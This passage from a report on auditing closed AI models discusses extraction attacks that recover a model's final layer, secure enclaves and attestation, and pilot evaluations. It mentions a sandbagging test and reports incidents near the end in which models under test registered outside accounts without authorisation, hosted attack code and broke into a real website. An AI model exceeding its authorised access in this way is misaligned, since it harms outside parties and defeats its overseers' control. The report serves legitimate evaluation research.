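Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, went further and recovered the final layer, or a mathematically equivalent version of it. With OpenAI's permission, they did this for two of its older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. They did not publish that width, but Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated it at about 4,096.

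The researchers' web summary, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how the companies responded. Google changed its service after a 90-day warning period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited how customers could combine the option that showed probabilities with the one that adjusted the scores of chosen tokens, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let customers adjust token scores, so its models were not vulnerable.

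The researchers think the attack probably can't be extended to steal a whole model, because it depends on the simple arithmetic of the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks for traces of the layer beneath. So far the leak is limited to one layer and some facts about the design. Still, a developer who grants an auditor full output scores, a fairly shallow kind of access, also reveals the model's width.

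Auditors could also use the leak. Finlayson and colleagues found that the pattern in the scores identifies a model almost like a signature, so outsiders could check which model a company is serving and notice an unannounced update. A developer that closes the leak to protect its design also removes this check.

### Sending the analysis to the model

De facto white-box access lets an auditor run a program on a model's weights without receiving a copy of them. An auditor could use this access to investigate whether a hospital's assistant can tell a test from real use, even when it doesn't say so.

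1. The developer supplies a mock model, with the same interface as the real one but meaningless weights, and the auditor uses it to write and debug the analysis.
2. The auditor submits a program. It will run the real model on 2,000 texts, half of them tests and half real questions, record the activations, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart.
3. The developer checks that the program doesn't copy the weights into its results.
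4. The program runs beside the weights, on the developer's machines or on protected hardware elsewhere.
5. A filter inspects the results. It releases "the probe was right on 91 percent of new texts" and holds back the activations.

The auditor learns that the model's activations distinguish tests from real use, and leaves with one number.

How much the filter should release depends on which secret it protects. GLM-5.1, a large Chinese model, has about 744 billion weights, which take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each. If an auditor could take out 10 megabytes a day, copying the whole model would take about 204 years. The same limit would not protect a small secret, since a hidden width of 4,096 fits in two bytes. A cap on volume can therefore make stealing the weights impractical, but protecting facts about the design requires either a person who reads the results or a promise of secrecy from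 the auditor.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, would turn such arrangements into a standard. It combines protected hardware, a controlled way to export results, and an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that gives auditors signals from inside the model without the raw weights. It offers three ways to distribute trust between the parties, so that more developers might agree to take part. According to the proposal, the protected hardware is ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

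### How an enclave keeps both sides' secrets

If the auditor's program runs on the developer's ordinary computers, the developer can read it and may train on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. If the auditor instead copies the weights to its own computers, the developer loses control of them.

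A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot see inside. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. An administrator who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

Both sides also need to know what software is running in the enclave, since a program there could send the secrets out. They find out through attestation. As each piece of software loads, the enclave computes a hash, a short number that serves as the software's fingerprint. If someone changed the 50 in the fan program to 5A, the fingerprint would be completely different. The processor then signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key derived from numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for the signature.

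An auditor can't tell from a fingerprint alone which software is running, so it compiles the published source code, computes the fingerprint of the result, and compares the two fingerprints. This works only if every build of the same source is identical, the condition that took Huawei's reviewers years to approach. The auditor also sends a fresh random number for the processor to include in its signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The auditor sends its test questions only if the fingerprints and the random number match, and the developer makes the same checks before sending the weights.

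The code that runs the model or grades its answers may also be secret. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts call only approved functions. Hidden code can add and multiply, for example, but it can't open a network connection.

### Whether customers get the model that the auditor saw

An auditor might examine a careful, honest model while the company serves its customers a different one. Testing can't rule this out, since two models may give the same answers to every question the auditor asks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) similarly points out that red-team tests can't verify which model a company is serving.

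Attestation could show that the model an auditor inspects is the one customers use. If the software in the enclave also fingerprints the weights as it loads them, the auditor can publish that fingerprint. The company would then serve its customers from enclaves too, and anyone could check that the fingerprints match. Microsoft's cloud service already publishes a policy specifying the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The fingerprints have to cover the software as well as the weights, because faults in Anthropic's serving code in 2025 made answers worse without any change to the model.

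This requires the company to run its product in enclaves, which most of the industry doesn't yet do. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing such a service. The service is meant to keep customers' prompts private, but an auditor could use the same certificates to learn what was running, and public logs of them would allow someone to check months later.

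### Proof without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would be guessing, and would get 20 rounds right only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

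A developer could similarly publish a fingerprint of its weights and then prove, for each answer, that the model with that fingerprint produced it. Nobody would have to see the weights or trust a chip maker, but the proofs take a lot of computing. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls them "prohibitive" and treats enclaves as the efficient alternative, though the work it cites on the proofs dates from 2017 and 2024. Even a proof that took little computing would establish only that the calculation was done correctly, so an auditor would still have to decide which calculation reveals whether a model is safe.

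### What the pilots tested

In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that evaluation in enclaves was one to four years away. The first such test on a company's secret model took place about 14 months later.

| Pilot | Model | Hardware | What the outsiders ran | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, an old public model | A GPU enclave | Five rows of a biology dataset | None given |
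| Google DeepMind with AVERI, and with Singapore's AI safety institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not given | One Nvidia H100 chip | Secret prompts about dangerous or harmful content | Less than 5% extra computing, a figure from Nvidia |
| Pour Demain, on Tinfoil's service, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights | Eight Nvidia H200 chips | Tools that record activations | 33–38% extra time |

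In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the second pilot as the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model in the "frontier class". The non-profit OpenMined supplied the coordinating software. AVERI used prompts from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute brought its own prompts about harmful content in the local context. The model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is one of Google's smaller models. It had to fit on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which holds at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each.

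The pilot was less secure than the design. Google's engineers found it too hard to rebuild the model's code from open-source parts, so AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect all of it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google owned the model and the data centre, and it also signed and verified the attestation reports. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, disclose all these limits. Because of them, AVERI's confidence that Google couldn't read the prompts still rested partly on trusting Google.

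The evaluators also sent prompts and read answers, which is black-box access. The enclave protected their questions better than an ordinary connection would have, but it didn't let them look inside the model.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested the deeper kind of access by running GLM-5.1 in an enclave with an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out activations as each layer runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* and conclude that the slowdown is acceptable. Both work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service.

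Their measurements suggest that the tool slows a test more than the enclave does. In a breakdown that seems to use another model, a test took 0.445 seconds normally and 0.494 in an enclave. With the tool attached, it took 1.567 seconds outside the enclave and 2.168 inside. An audit of this kind would therefore take almost five times as long as ordinary use. With the tool, the computer has to give the chip its instructions one at a time instead of replaying a recorded sequence, and each exchange takes longer when the enclave has to encrypt it. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could reduce the delay.

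None of the three pilots put a secret model and white-box tools in the same enclave, which is what a safety auditor of a closed model would need. The pilot with a secret model gave shallow access, and the one with deep access used a model whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that the secure infrastructure in place falls short of what is possible. The American government's centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined to work on this gap, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

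### Who controls the interface

An enclave can prove that the agreed program ran, but auditors still need the developer to agree to a program that runs the tests they need. In the sandbagging game, the auditors had to fine-tune a model on the hacking test to expose Oak. If a developer's interface had let them read activations but not train the model, they would probably have missed Oak, even with valid certificates for every program they ran. Microsoft's ban on using its source to look for patent problems similarly limited what people with access could investigate.

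In the scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, code runs only when both sides approve it. That protects the auditor from the developer's code but gives the developer a veto over every analysis. Whichever side launches the enclave can also switch it off.

An auditor can ask for the list of permitted analyses before starting, and publish any refusals. The developer could still refuse a request, such as one to fine-tune the model, but a hospital or an insurer could then see that the auditor hadn't tried it.

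### What the limits on results prevent

The probe in the hospital example worked because the auditor knew what to look for. Auditors often don't know that, and neither did developers debugging a Windows CE device.

Limits on how much data an auditor can take away make open-ended exploration difficult. In a model with 60 layers and a hidden width of 4,096, recording one two-byte activation for each unit of width in each layer produces about half a megabyte per token. An auditor with a daily allowance of 10 megabytes could take away the activations for about 20 tokens, roughly one sentence.

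Approval also takes time. If the developer needs a day to review each program, an auditor with 20 business days gets 20 attempts, which leaves little room for exploration. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had become a bigger obstacle than computing.

A developer could let auditors browse activations freely on a screen but take away only their conclusions. The auditors would need to work on site or through a remote screen that the developer or someone else monitors, and readers of their reports would have to accept the conclusions without much of the evidence.

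### Trusting the chip maker

Enclaves replace trust in the developer with trust in other companies. The lowest layers of software on the processor are secret, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild and check them. If the secret numbers in the chips leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to vouch for them, attestation would prove nothing. Trask and colleagues answer that the secret layers are identical for every user, so the operator can't alter them to target one victim. They add that cheating would take collusion between the cloud company and the manufacturer. These points will reassure an American auditor of an American model more than a government that distrusts American chip makers, as Britain distrusted Huawei.

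Physical access is a more immediate problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that enclaves are not designed to withstand an attacker who can handle the machine, so both sides must also trust whoever guards it. Hosting the audit in the developer's data centre puts the auditor's questions at risk, while hosting it in the auditor's puts the weights at risk. Both sides would be better off using a third party's data centre.

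The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers the technology insufficient on its own to secure a whole system and advises users to adopt it only where the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Miller describes a recent incident in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone would use them, after which a large reseller of AI services cut off three providers. One of the three apparently ran only enclaves. The incident shows that using an enclave doesn't guarantee that prompts stay secret, but with only three cases and no public explanation of how the secrets got out, it doesn't show that anyone broke an enclave.

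Still, a developer deciding whether to admit auditors should compare an enclave with the alternatives. Even an imperfect enclave protects the weights much better than sending the auditor a copy, and it lets the auditor see more than refusing access would.

### Going to the developer's office

In the low-technology option, auditors work in the developer's building, on its computers, and leave with their notes. Brundage and colleagues describe two arrangements that companies already use to share secrets. A clean room is an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information, and a clean team is a group of people who may see the information but take no part in competitive decisions.

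Inspecting the model on screen suits exploration, because auditors can follow a clue without waiting for a filter to release the last result. It also doesn't depend on new chips. But the developer can watch which questions the auditors ask, and the auditors have little proof that the model on the screen is the one customers use. They could ask for an attestation report here too, but then they would again have to trust the chip maker.

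Sometimes an auditor doesn't need direct access to the model. Before releasing its open models, gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune them into a serious biological or cyber threat. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that the fine-tuning took a lot of resources, so the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. It shared records of the tests over several weeks and collected recommendations. The review required few resources from the assessors, and their advice could improve the tests, but they were judging an experiment that OpenAI had designed and run.

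### When the model's actions leave the room

All these measures are meant to prevent leaks of the weights or the auditor's questions. In the summer of 2026, evaluators found that a model under test could also do damage outside the room without its weights leaving.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. The first occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, apparently in the same round of tests as the Claude Mythos 5 incident. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also ran with its safeguards off and had an internet connection for downloading tools. The institute specified which simulated networks the model could attack, but not how it could use the internet. Without authorisation, the model registered accounts with outside services and put attack code on a publicly accessible server. There is no evidence that the server harmed anyone. The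 tests began on 25 July, and the institute noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

The second incident happened at Irregular, which had told the models they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had given them access, and the exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, and used credentials it found there.

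Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help with dangerous models, because an enclave would halt if a model altered its own weights or test environment. Attestation wouldn't have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used a connection that the institute had opened on purpose. It might have helped at Irregular, if the fingerprints had covered the network settings and someone had compared them with the plan.

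Auditors often need the safeguards off, so they may be running a more dangerous version of a model than any customer has, on a network they built themselves. OpenAI responded by announcing a review of how it handles outside tests. The review would cover how to identify riskier tests, when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, how evaluators should isolate and monitor the model, and when they must stop. OpenAI also planned to meet other developers, government institutes and evaluators to agree on shared practices. It promised to do this work in the following weeks and didn't change any rules in the announcement.
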